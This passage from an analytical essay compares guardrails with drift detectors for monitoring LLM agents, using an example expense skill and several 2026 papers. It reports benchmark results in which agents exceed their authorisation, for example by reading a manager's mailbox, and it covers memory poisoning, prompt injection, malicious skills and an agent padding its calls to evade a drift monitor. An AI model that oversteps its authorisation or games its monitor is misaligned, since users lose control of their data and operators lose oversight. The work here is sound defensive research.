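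B3IT finds tied prompts by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. An exactly tied prompt has a 75% chance of passing this test. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs that Chauvin and colleagues tried. They report that B3IT's accuracy is close to that of log-probability tracking, and that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only the model's answers.

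The company can use either method to decide when to run the old receipts again, but neither shows whether the expense skill still works. A new graphics card at the provider or a retrained model can trigger an alarm, and either change may be harmless. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also answer them with the old model to hide a change, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

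### Measuring a shift in tool use

A model that passes these checks can still change how it carries out a task, for example because its memory has filled up with notes or because employees now phrase their requests differently. One simple way to detect such a change in the trajectories is to compare each tool's share of the agent's calls with its share during an approved period.

The usual measure for such a comparison is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If tool *i* has share p_i in the reference and q_i now, and m_i is the midpoint between them, then

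JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

A tool with a share of zero in one set adds nothing to that set's sum. The result, in bits, is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common. Unlike some related measures, it stays finite when the agent uses a tool that was absent from the reference.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, gives the tool shares of a simulated agent in the first and last 50 steps of a run in which its habits gradually change. From those shares, the divergence works out as follows:

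| Tool | First 50 steps | Last 50 steps | Midpoint | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 36% | 16% | 26% | 0.028 |
| Query | 36% | 10% | 23% | 0.056 |
| Write | 14% | 32% | 23% | 0.026 |
| Send | 6% | 38% | 22% | 0.094 |
| Execute | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.000 |
| Delegate | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0.020 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.224 |

The row for sending, for example, comes from ½ × 0.06 × log₂(0.06/0.22) + ½ × 0.38 × log₂(0.38/0.22). It accounts for two-fifths of the total, so someone investigating an alarm would start with what the agent has been sending, even though all the actions in the table are permitted.

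Fernandez's monitor adds two measurements to the divergence. Its score is 0.40 times the divergence, plus 0.35 times the average riskiness of the tools (on a scale the operator sets beforehand), plus 0.25 times a measure of how far the length of delegation chains has moved from the reference. The third term is meant to detect chains that grow while the tool shares stay the same, which can happen when an agent hands a task to a second agent, which hands it to a third.

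The counts leave out what each call contains and the order of the calls. An expense agent that emails the trip folder to an outsider instead of sending the spreadsheet to finance still makes one mail call. An agent that sends first and asks for confirmation afterwards uses the same tools as one that asks first. A company can count finer categories, such as mail inside and outside the company, or pairs of consecutive calls, but each category then has fewer calls, which makes the score less reliable.

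### Sample size and delay

A small sample usually gives a score above zero even if the agent has not changed. Suppose an agent uses two tools equally often in the long run. In ten calls, it will use each exactly five times only about a quarter of the time. A seven-to-three split is common and scores 0.03 bits against an even reference. Because the divergence cannot be negative, these chance differences do not cancel out, and the average score without drift is positive.

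For reasonably large samples, a standard approximation gives that average as

(k − 1) / (8 ln 2) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where *k* is the number of tools and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of calls in the two samples. With six tools and 50 calls in each sample, it is 0.036 bits. The 0.224 bits in the example are therefore well beyond what chance would produce, but a score of 0.04 would mean nothing.

The number of calls also determines how soon a detector can raise an alarm. Suppose an agent switches abruptly from the behaviour in the first column of the table to that in the second, and the detector always uses the latest 50 or 200 calls. Each threshold is set so that 5% of samples without drift would exceed it.

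| Calls in each sample | Average score, no drift | Threshold | Calls until the average score reaches the threshold | Average score after a shift one-fifth as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.036 | 0.080 | About 20 | 0.048 |
| 200 | 0.009 | 0.020 | About 40 | 0.021 |

The sample of 50 reacts sooner because new calls fill it faster. But if the agent moves only a fifth of the way from its old behaviour to the new, the score stays below the threshold in most samples of 50, however long the company waits. The sample of 200 has an even chance of detecting a shift of that size once new calls have filled it. An expense agent that makes ten calls per trip would need 20 trips to fill that sample, which could take one company a month and another a year. Running both sample sizes together covers more cases but causes more false alarms.

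These figures assume that each call is independent of the one before, but a skill makes its calls in a set order. An operator should therefore find the threshold by comparing batches of approved runs with each other and recording how high the scores go.

Smoothing adds to the delay. Fernandez's monitor averages each new score with earlier ones, giving the newest a weight of 15%. After a sudden jump, the smoothed score takes 19 steps to move 95% of the way to the new level. The averaging filters out a single odd step, but a hijacked agent could finish its work in fewer than 19 steps.

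Gradual changes take longer to detect. In Fernandez's simulations, drift begins at step 50, and the alarm threshold is 0.20. The abstract gives delays of up to 258 steps, but that figure counts from the start of the run. Counted from the start of the drift, the delays are:

| Simulated change | Delay in a run of 300 steps | Delay in a run of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| More use of medium-risk tools | 206 | 744 |
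| Longer chains of delegation | 80 | 286 |
| More use of medium- and high-risk tools | 208 | 752 |

In the longer runs, the same shift seems to have been spread over more steps, and the delay grew almost in proportion. The timings at most illustrate the method, since no language model chose the tools in these runs and some of the published scores do not follow from the paper's own table.

### References that move with the agent

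Some monitors compare the agent with its own recent behaviour and update that reference as they go, which can hide slow drift. Suppose mail makes up 10% of the expense agent's calls in January, and its share rises by 2.5 percentage points a month until it reaches 40% a year later. The first month's change scores 0.001 bits, far too little to notice. Comparing the start of the year with the end gives 0.091 bits, but a monitor that looks back only one month never makes that comparison.

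Fernandez shows the effect with a detector whose reference includes the agent's recent steps. As the simulated agent turned to riskier tools, the detector's score rose to 0.388 at step 261. As the reference came to include the new behaviour, the score fell to 0.270 by the end of the run, although the agent had moved further from its original behaviour. His monitor instead uses the tool shares from the first 50 steps as a fixed reference.

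A frozen reference creates work too. If the company changes the skill so that it also emails a receipt to each traveller, the share of mail calls rises for a good reason, and the alarm will continue until somebody approves a new reference. They should review recent runs before approving it. If the company resets the reference whenever the alarm becomes annoying, it effectively has a moving reference. A reference from a quiet August will also not fit the busy weeks after a conference, so the company could keep separate references for quiet and busy periods.

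A frozen reference also preserves any fault the agent had at the start, such as reading more files than the task needs.

### Overreach during a session

Such overreach appears to be common when agents have the opportunity. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do more than they are authorized to do when no attacker is involved. In their example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and supplies the contact's record. One agent writes the email from that record, while another also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox for details that would improve the draft.

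A language model generated the benchmark's 648 tasks from public agent skills, and the researchers ran them with simulated tools. Each task has a permitted way to finish and several tempting shortcuts. For example, a tool's result might contain a remark suggesting that another source has richer information, but no instruction to consult it. A shortcut can go beyond the permitted data, tools, scope or time (carrying on after the agent should have stopped). A run counts as drifting if it contains any call on the task's list of unauthorised calls, so drift in this benchmark means breaking a rule rather than departing from a reference.

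The researchers tested 13 models, six of which are shown here:

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authorisation | Completed the task without exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
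| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks also made unauthorised calls more often. The low figure for Llama 4 Maverick is not very reassuring, because an agent that does very little has few chances to do something forbidden. The unauthorised calls were seldom necessary, since at least one run finished without any for 86% of the tasks analysed.

These rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs included a shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the highest rate in the table, was one of the two models in those trials, so the selection favoured tasks on which it takes shortcuts. A human reviewer checked 20 of the finished tasks and judged the permitted path workable in only 70% of them.

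An agent that oversteps on a task usually does so again when it repeats the task. The three models with the highest rates of overreach overstepped in 83 to 86% of their attempts at tasks where they did so at least once. A reference recorded from an agent's own runs would therefore contain the overreach, and later runs would match it. For the expense skill, somebody has to list the folders a trip report requires and check the approved runs against that list before using them as the reference.

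Agents tended to collect too much data between a fifth and halfway through a run. They went beyond the task's scope or carried on too long mostly in the second half, and used forbidden tools later still. A monitor that reads trajectories only after the session ends would detect all of these behaviours, but too late to stop the agent reading the manager's mailbox. A check early in the session on the number and type of files opened could flag the excess collection while it is still happening.

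Changing how the agent works did not solve the problem. When software had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan first and then carry out the plan, the model overreached in 8% of runs, down from 61%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

### Instructions lost in long sessions

An agent can also stop following a rule because the rule is no longer in the model's context window. When a long session fills the window, many runtimes replace the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Suppose an employee begins by saying "Don't send anything to finance until I've checked the total", and then spends two hours sorting out receipts from four trips. If the summary lists the trips and receipts but leaves out that instruction, the agent will probably send finance the spreadsheet as soon as it is ready.

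None of the checks described so far would detect this, because the skill's files and the model are unchanged and the agent normally sends a spreadsheet to finance at that point. Repeated summaries make the loss more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given instruction. The instruction then has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. Any rate below 100% compounds in the same way.

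The instructions in force before the summary are an unusually clear reference for detecting this type of drift. A runtime can store them separately and compare them with each new summary. A text search would find instructions repeated word for word, but a model would have to judge whether a paraphrase kept the meaning. Putting the original wording back after every summary is simpler and makes detection unnecessary for the stored instructions. Somebody still has to decide which of the employee's remarks count as instructions.

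Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, takes up a related problem, in which coding agents forget a user's constraints over hundreds of turns or claim agreements that the user never made. His detector, Compass, works with hosted models because it needs no access to their internals. The user supplies short sentences that describe good practice and known mistakes, such as checking a live web page after an update or assuming that the update worked. An embedding model turns each sentence, and each new request from the user, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The score is

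drift(q) = (average similarity to the three closest good sentences) − (average similarity to the three closest bad ones)

where *q* is the request. If the score falls below −0.032, or one bad sentence is a very close match, Compass adds a warning to the text that the agent reads.

Compass's weakness is its choice of *q*, because it scores the user's request rather than the agent's actions. "File my expenses from Oslo" gets the same score whether the agent waits for approval or sends the spreadsheet immediately. Compass can flag requests that resemble past mistakes, but that is not the same as detecting that an agent has forgotten a rule.

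The evidence for its accuracy is also thin. On 100 requests written for the test, the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.79 when Wang rewrote the reference sentences to sound like real requests. It reached 0.92 after he added sentences based on requests the detector had got wrong, so that last figure was measured partly on requests he had used to improve the detector. The abstract reports 0.83 on separate data from real sessions, but the body of the paper says those results are still to come.

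Wang also tested whether the warnings change what agents do, which few papers on detection attempt. Six models answered 20 risky requests with and without the warning, and another model scored the answers for safety from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the four kinds of behaviour scored, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved noticeably, from 0.800 to 0.871 (p < 0.05), which is weak evidence given four comparisons. Resistance to destructive commands fell slightly, and Wang suggests that the warning may make a destructive command seem more familiar because it quotes the bad example. Compass, like SkillSonar, leaves the decision to the model whose behaviour is in doubt.

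### Poisoned memories

Many agents save notes from one session and retrieve them in later ones. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory can redirect the agent long after the original attack. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves five notes before booking a flight. One looks suspicious but has no effect on the booking. Another looks like a routine payment note but contains the address of an attacker's payment page.

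The most reliable way to identify the harmful note is to remove its influence and see whether the agent acts differently. The researchers do this in advance, on recorded tasks. They return the agent to the moment before an action, have a language model remove any harmful instruction from one note, and continue the run with and without the change. They record whether the next action changed, whether an attack or policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

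Doing this for every note during a live session would be too slow, so the researchers train a small language model to predict the four results from the task, the steps so far and the notes. DriftGuard takes the highest of the four predicted probabilities as a note's risk. When the risk passes a threshold, another model rewrites the note before the agent acts on it, so DriftGuard is partly a guardrail. In tests on three benchmarks with three kinds of attack, it reduced the attack success rate from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agents completed more tasks than they did without protection. It added 1.5 seconds per task.

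Its accuracy as a detector is more modest, mainly because so few notes are harmful. The paper gives the share of harmful notes and the recall at a false positive rate of 10%, from which the precision follows:

| Benchmark and agent's model | Harmful notes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench, Gemma 4 12B | 2.7% | 48% | 12% |
| MPBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | 55% | 19% |
| MINJA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.4% | 67% | 31% |
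| AgentPoison, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.6% | 73% | 46% |

On MPBench with Gemma, about seven of every eight flagged notes would be harmless. DriftGuard can tolerate this because a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary rewrite, and the rewriting model is meant to keep the useful content. But when the researchers lowered the threshold until almost every note was rewritten, task completion collapsed. DriftGuard also tests one note at a time, so it may miss two notes that are harmful only in combination.

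### When bad sessions are rare

Those benchmarks exist to study attacks, so harmful cases are much more common in them than in ordinary work. Suppose that one session in 1,000 goes wrong, and that a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 5%. Both would be good results by the standards of the detectors above. Over 100,000 sessions, it would produce these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
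|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good sessions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, which is a precision of 1.8%. In general, if π is the share of bad sessions, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A company with 200 sessions a day would get about ten alarms a day. One alarm every five or six days would be correct, so investigators would check around 55 false alarms for each real problem.

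Raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more, but for half of the alarms to be right, it would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%, or about one false alarm per 1,100 harmless sessions. To show that a detector is that good, a company would need thousands of sessions that it knows to be harmless.

A second check on the flagged sessions can raise precision. If it has the same recall and false positive rate as the first detector, and its errors are independent of the first's, 81 bad sessions and about 250 good ones remain flagged, and precision rises to 24%. However, it misses nine bad sessions that the first detector caught. Independence is hard to achieve when both checks use the same trajectory. It is more plausible when the second uses different evidence, such as the results of rerunning the expense skill on receipts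 whose correct total the company already knows.

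## Why neither mechanism can replace the other

A guardrail can enforce only the limits that somebody has given it, so an agent can drift in harmful ways without being blocked. A drift detector may catch such changes, but it compares the agent only with the behavior the company approved. If that behavior was already unsafe, the detector will not report it.

### What a guardrail can enforce

The theory of runtime checks, which predates LLM agents, treats a run as a sequence of actions and a policy as the set of sequences that comply. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. For example, "Never email anyone outside the company" is a safety property because the first outside email permanently violates it. The requirement that a confirmation eventually follow every payment is not a safety property, since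 a missing confirmation could still arrive.

Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also hold back an action and insert it later. It can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both.

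Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to agents that use tools, whose actions are often irreversible. Ray requires that a guardrail never let a run break the policy and never block or alter an action in a run that would have complied. A guardrail that decides before each action can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property and the guardrail can work out from the actions so far whether the next one would break the policy.

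Suppose the company lets the expense agent pay claims under 50 euros directly. Such a guardrail then cannot enforce the confirmation rule. If it allows a payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the money has already gone. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. Kairos delays some actions in a staging area, which gives it some of an edit automaton's power, but a delay does not help if the agent needs the bank's receipt before it can confirm anything.

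Rules about history are within reach. One of Ray's examples is a daily limit on payments to each recipient. If a recipient has already received *s* that day, the proposed payment is *v* and the limit is *c*, the guardrail allows the payment when

s + v ≤ c

With a total spending limit of 200 euros, four payments of 45 euros go through, but a fifth of the same size does not because it would bring the total to 225 euros. A ban on sending anything after the user has revoked the agent's access also depends on earlier events.

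The proof assumes that the guardrail checks every condition in a rule correctly. "Never email personal data to an unapproved address" is a safety property too, but someone or something has to judge whether a text contains personal data. Ray shows that if this judge is fallible, the information available to it sets a minimum on how many harmless actions it blocks at a given rate of missed violations. Adding judges that read the same information cannot lower that minimum.

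Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, so recordings of unguarded runs poorly predict a guardrail's effect. Ray ran a small agent through 949 test episodes with and without a model-based gate. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 paired tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Ray takes those five as evidence that a block can lead an agent to take other actions that let an attack succeed, although variation between runs may explain some of them. A company that installs a guardrail should probably record a new behavioural reference afterwards, because the guarded agent may use its tools differently.

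### Whether a guardrail's verdicts can reveal drift

Fernandez, whose monitor compares an agent's tool use with a fixed reference, also claims to prove that no guardrail of the usual kind could do the monitor's job. Let A₀ be the set of runs within the range that the company approved. Let g(τ) be the guardrail's verdict on a run τ, which is 1 if any action broke a rule and 0 otherwise. The argument then goes as follows:

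1. The guardrail checks each action separately against fixed rules, without consulting A₀.
2. At least one run is in A₀.
3. At least one possible run is outside A₀.
4. Therefore, some run breaks no rule but is still outside A₀.
5. Therefore, an approved run and an unapproved run can both get the verdict 0, and nothing calculated from the verdict can tell them apart.

Step 4 does not follow from the first three. Suppose the company approves of every run in which the expense agent deletes no files, and the guardrail's only rule forbids deleting files. The guardrail checks each action separately, and some runs are approved while others are not, so all three premises hold. But every unapproved run contains a deletion and gets the verdict 1, and no approved run does, so the verdict matches the company's approval perfectly and the conclusion is false.

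The published proof replaces each forbidden action in an unapproved run with a permitted one. Its claim that the new run must still be unapproved depends on the original having broken a requirement about the run as a whole, such as a minimum share of safe tools, but the theorem's premises include no such requirement. In the deletion example, replacing the deletion with a permitted action makes the run approved.

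A defender of the theorem could reply that the paper describes A₀ as depending on whole runs and requires the guardrail's checks to be "independent" of it. If "independent" means only that the guardrail does not consult A₀ when it runs, the deletion example still meets the requirement. If it means that the rules and the approved range must not coincide, the premise assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

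The repair is to state the missing premise openly. The approved range has to be narrower than the rules, so that among the runs that break no rule, at least one is approved and at least one is not. In symbols, there are runs τ₁ and τ₂ such that

τ₁ ∈ A₀, τ₂ ∉ A₀ and g(τ₁) = g(τ₂) = 0

The conclusion then follows directly and no longer needs the first premise, because it doesn't matter how the guardrail produces its verdicts. The repaired result therefore also covers guardrails that track earlier actions, as long as their rules still allow more than the approved range.

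An agent can follow every rule and still exceed limits the rules leave out, and a skill's rules will usually leave some out. The company's rules let the expense agent email anyone in the company, but in the approved runs it sent one spreadsheet per trip. If it starts sending forty emails per trip, it has left the approved range without breaking a rule.

The result also applies only to the guardrail's verdicts. The hook that checks a tool call receives the whole call and can log the calls it allows as well as those it blocks. Such a log is enough to calculate how the agent's tool use has changed. Fernandez accepts that the theorem would not apply to a guardrail with access to the reference, and presents the monitor as the smallest addition that provides this access. One program could therefore do both jobs, but it would need a reference as well as a set of rules.

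Verdicts can reveal some drift even without a log. If the guardrail blocked two of the expense agent's calls in January and thirty in June, the agent has probably changed, or the attacks on it have. The theorem shows only that verdicts alone can't reveal all drift, because some changes produce no blocks.

### A simulated guardrail that could never fire

Fernandez illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent whose tool use gradually changes. Over the simulation's 300 steps, the monitor's score rises but the guardrail raises no alarm. Neither of the guardrail's two rules could have been triggered, however the agent used its tools. One banned two tools that were not among the six the agent could use. The other limited delegation chains to a depth of ten, and the depth in this simulation was always one.

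The paper's other tests have the same weakness. In one simulation the delegation chains grew, but only to a depth of five. A test in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, used no forbidden tools either. The zeros follow from the design, as does LeanGuard's perfect record against forbidden calls. The paper presents these runs as an illustration rather than a proof, but they show only that a guardrail does not trigger when none of its rules apply.

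The paper goes further and claims that "no rule-based system can separate" the first and last 50 steps of the run, but its own figures suggest that one could. Sends made up 3 of the first 50 calls (6%) and 19 of the last 50 (38%). A rule that allows at most ten sends in every 50 calls would have passed the first batch and blocked the eleventh send in the last. Such a limit is a safety property, and the guardrail needs only a counter to enforce it.

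But the company would have had to choose sending as the action to limit. In the same run, writing also rose and database queries fell, and a different agent might have changed in some other way. A detector that compares all the shares at once does not require anyone to guess which ones will change. This is the real advantage of drift detection, and establishing it does not require an impossibility theorem.

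An operator can at least avoid rules that never fire. Ray shows that a program can check in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything, if the rules use only counters that go up and compare each one with a fixed number. Daily limits and bans after revocation both qualify. Such a check would have shown that the list of forbidden tools in this simulation could never block anything. If the rules can use two counters that also go down, and test whether they have reached zero, no program can give the right answer for every set of rules.

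### What a drift detector cannot do

A detector that needs several observations cannot stop the first harmful call. If the expense agent obeys a hidden instruction in a receipt and sends one extra email in a sample of 50 calls, the divergence from the reference rises by about 0.001 bits. To avoid alarms from ordinary variation in samples of that size, the threshold has to be about 80 times that rise. By the time the detector has enough calls to detect the change, the outsider has had the trip folder for days.

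Some delays are shorter. In a test that Fernandez ran through n8n, a workflow automation tool, the monitor's score passed the alarm threshold nine steps after an abrupt shift. In the LangGraph test, where the change was gradual, the alarm came an average of 126 steps after the drift began, over six runs. Even a nine-step delay is too long to stop a payment made in the first step. A company could set the detector to react to a single unusual call, such as an email to a new address, but the alarm would then also sound whenever the agent first copied in an employee's new manager.

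File checks do not have this delay, but they would miss an instruction hidden in a receipt because it changes none of the skill's files.

Faster detection would not help against a skill that was malicious when the company approved it and has not changed since. A company could have two expense skills, one honest and one that has sent a copy of every spreadsheet to an outsider since its first run. If neither changes, each matches its own reference. Both then have a drift score of zero, apart from chance variation, and no calculation based on the score can distinguish them. The reasoning is the same as in the repaired version of Fernandez's theorem. Likewise, a skill that follows the rules may still have changed.

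Anyone who first installed postmark-mcp with its backdoor already in place was in this position, and so were users of the ClawHavoc skills.

The same thing happens without malice. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) checked recorded runs of customer-service agents against the agents' written policies. The policies forbid an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Of the runs in which Claude 3.7 reached the right result, 97 to 99% broke this rule. If a company used those runs as its reference, later runs would match it very well.

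A company could compare a new skill with other companies' expense skills instead of with the skill's own past behavior. That would expose some skills that had always been malicious, but only if most of the others were benign and did the job in a similar way. An attacker who knows the reference can also work around it. Fernandez acknowledges that an agent that tried to keep its score low while drifting could escape detection. For example, it might make a few unnecessary reads for every extra email, so that email's share of its calls stayed the same.

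### Guardrails that remember the run

One objection to this contrast is that it is already disappearing, because newer guardrails also take account of the whole run.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. An ordinary list of permissions is the special case that ignores the path. The paper's example is an agent that reads a database and later emails someone outside the company. The agent has permission for both steps, and neither step alone reveals the possible leak. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

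*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) calls for "trajectory assurance" for the same reason, and notes that the problem can arise without an attacker. A hospital's agent might move several patients' discharges earlier, each for a good reason, but the changes together might break a rule about how long the hospital must observe its patients. The paper argues that most current guards miss such cases because they check one action at a time.

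Xiao and colleagues built a guardrail of this kind, called ContrAgent. Its rules are called contracts, but they describe what the agent must do and are unrelated to the environment contracts checked by contract SkillGuard. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. One example in the paper requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after the approval arrives, ContrAgent blocks the refund before it takes effect.

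ContrAgent turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that reads one action at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. A rule that approval must precede a refund needs one state for "not yet approved" and another for "approved". A refund proposed in the first state is a violation. The program keeps running totals outside the automaton and compares them with their limits at each step. The check uses no model, so the same run always gets the same verdict.

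ContrAgent has two ways to handle a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow a payment. An operator can tighten the rule so that the confirmation must be the agent's next action after the payment. This stricter rule is a safety property, and ContrAgent enforces it by rejecting any other action until the agent complies. If the operator keeps the looser rule, the requirement stays pending throughout the session. ContrAgent reminds the agent of it at the end and records a violation if the confirmation never comes, but it cannot undo the payment.

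Xiao and colleagues tested the guardrail on SOPBench, which gives customer-service agents written procedures in seven fields, from banking to libraries. Some of the tasks are allowed under the procedure and others are not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
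| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

ContrAgent's lead is largest on complicated procedures. When a task had ten or more constraints, agents that had the procedure in their prompt completed only 18% of the allowed tasks, while those under ContrAgent completed at least 77%. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that define which tasks are forbidden, so the test measures how well a guardrail works when its rules are complete. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, which makes the software that ContrAgent grew out of.

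The rules were less complete in a test on AgentDojo's prompt injections. ContrAgent treated any address or account that first appeared in a tool's output as untrusted, and blocked actions directed at it unless the task called for them. Across recorded runs of 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the injection only distracted it from its work. In the rest, the call used values that were legitimate for the task. The result also depends on the benchmark's lists of legitimate targets, and a company would have to write its own lists. Because the researchers replayed old runs, they could not observe what the agents would have done after a block.

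### What each one compares against

Detectors have also become more like guardrails. A hash check can block a skill from loading, DriftGuard rewrites a suspicious note before the agent acts on it, and an operator can set any alarm to stop the run. Memory, timing and the ability to block therefore no longer distinguish the two mechanisms.

Guardrails and drift detectors still differ in the standard they apply. A guardrail checks a run against a rule, while a drift detector compares it with a reference set of approved runs. To classify an unfamiliar system, an operator can imagine giving it a run that matches every approved run but breaks a company rule. The system can flag this run only if it has the rule. To flag a run that breaks no rule but resembles none of the approved ones, it needs the reference.

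By this test, ContrAgent is a guardrail no matter how much of the run it remembers. When it scores a recorded run, it is still checking rules, but too late to prevent violations. It would become part of a drift detector if the company compared this month's number of violations with January's.

One could define every drift detector as a guardrail with a single rule, "do not differ from the reference". That definition is valid, but it saves the company no work, because someone would still have to record the reference, decide how much difference to tolerate, and approve a new reference when the skill changes. Those steps also do not determine what the expense agent should be allowed to do.

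The two standards also fail differently. A rule fails when nobody foresaw the case. For example, an expense policy written before the agent could make payments may not limit them. A reference fails when the approved behaviour was already bad. Using both standards helps because a team can fail to foresee a case and still have approved good behaviour, or the reverse.

### Systems that use both

*SKILLSENTRY*, by Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes a system that checks whether an agent follows its skill properly. A language model reads the skill's document and extracts the steps, their order and which ones are required. It then searches records of successful and failed runs for actions that tended to accompany failure. In the resulting guidance, the extracted steps work like a set of rules, and the actions linked to failure serve as a kind of reference.

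SkillSentry, which is unrelated to either SkillGuard, enforces prerequisites more strictly than lessons from past failures. If the agent attempts a step before its prerequisites, a hook denies the action and returns a hint about what is missing. For the expense skill, this could stop the agent from writing the spreadsheet before it had fetched the exchange rates. If an action resembles one from an earlier failure, the hook denies it once with an explanation, but allows it if the agent tries again. Lu and colleagues treat past failures as advice because an action that went wrong in one task may be right in another. Actions go ahead if they match nothing in the guidance or if SkillSentry itself fails.

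In tests with 15 skills and four combinations of agent and model, SkillSentry raised the average task success rate from 62.6% to 77.7% and made results vary less between repeated runs. The tests included only skills with which every combination had succeeded at least once in five attempts, so the gain applies to tasks that the agents could already do but sometimes got wrong. Blocking accounts for only part of the gain, because SkillSentry also gives the agent advice at the start of each step, drawn from up to 50 earlier tasks with the same skill.

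SkillSentry is a tool for reliability and would be a poor defence against a malicious skill, because it takes its rules from the skill's own document. If the document listed "upload the folder to the archive server" as a required step and the agent skipped it, the check at the end of the task would prompt the agent to complete the upload.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, combine a rule and a reference in a single number. Their drift score is

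D = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules broken) + 0.4 × (divergence from a reference session)

where the divergence compares the agent's recent actions with those of a session that followed the rules. Some rules are hard, which means that one violation breaches the contract. Others are soft, and the framework tolerates a violation if the agent recovers within a set number of steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that perfect enforcement of the hard rules still leaves room for drift on the soft ones. An expense agent might never email an outsider, which a hard rule forbids, but gradually stop asking employees to check the total.

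The combined score can react to a skill that has always been malicious, because the first term rises when the agent breaks a rule, even one it has broken from the start. But the sum doesn't show which term has changed. The 0.224-bit change in tool use in Fernandez's example would add 0.09 to the score. An agent whose tool use had not changed would also score 0.09 if it broke 15% of its rules, assuming the rules carry equal weight. The first agent may need a new reference and the second needs to be stopped, so an operator should look at the two terms separately.

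### Eight cases with the expense skill

The table below compares the two mechanisms on the expense skill, assuming that someone honest wrote the guardrail's rules. These rules limit file access to the trip folder, emails to company addresses and payments to a daily total for each recipient. To detect drift, the company checks the hashes of the skill's files, the skill's environment contracts, the model's log probabilities and the agent's tool use against a fixed reference. Once a week, it also reruns the skill on old receipts whose correct total it knows.

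| Case | Guardrail | Drift detectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Theft on the first run.** The skill's script opens the user's saved passwords. | Blocks the script before the file opens, if the check covers what scripts do | No alarm, because there is no earlier behaviour to compare |
| **Hidden copy added by an update.** The skill now also sends each spreadsheet to an outside address. | Blocks the first copy, if the extra address appears in the tool call | Alarm when the agent loads the changed files, before any email |
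| **Changed API units.** The rate service inverts the rates it quotes. | Allows every call, unless a rule sets a plausible range for the rate | Probably no alarm until the weekly rerun, after some wrong spreadsheets have gone out |
| **Replaced model.** The provider puts a different model behind the same name. | No verdict on the replacement, but still blocks any forbidden call | Alarm within about a day if the change is large |
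| **Many small permitted payments.** The agent pays a series of false claims to one account. | Allows each payment until the next would exceed the daily total | Alarm only after enough payments to change the pattern of tool use |
| **Legitimate upgrade.** The skill now also emails a receipt to the traveller. | Allows the emails, because the traveller has a company address | Alarm when the agent loads the changed files, until someone approves them |
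| **Steady malice.** The skill has sent copies to an outside address since its first run. | Blocks every copy, starting with the first | No alarm at any time |
| **Slow change.** Mail rises from 10% to 40% of the agent's calls over a year. | Allows every email | Alarm after some months, but perhaps never if the reference moves with the agent |

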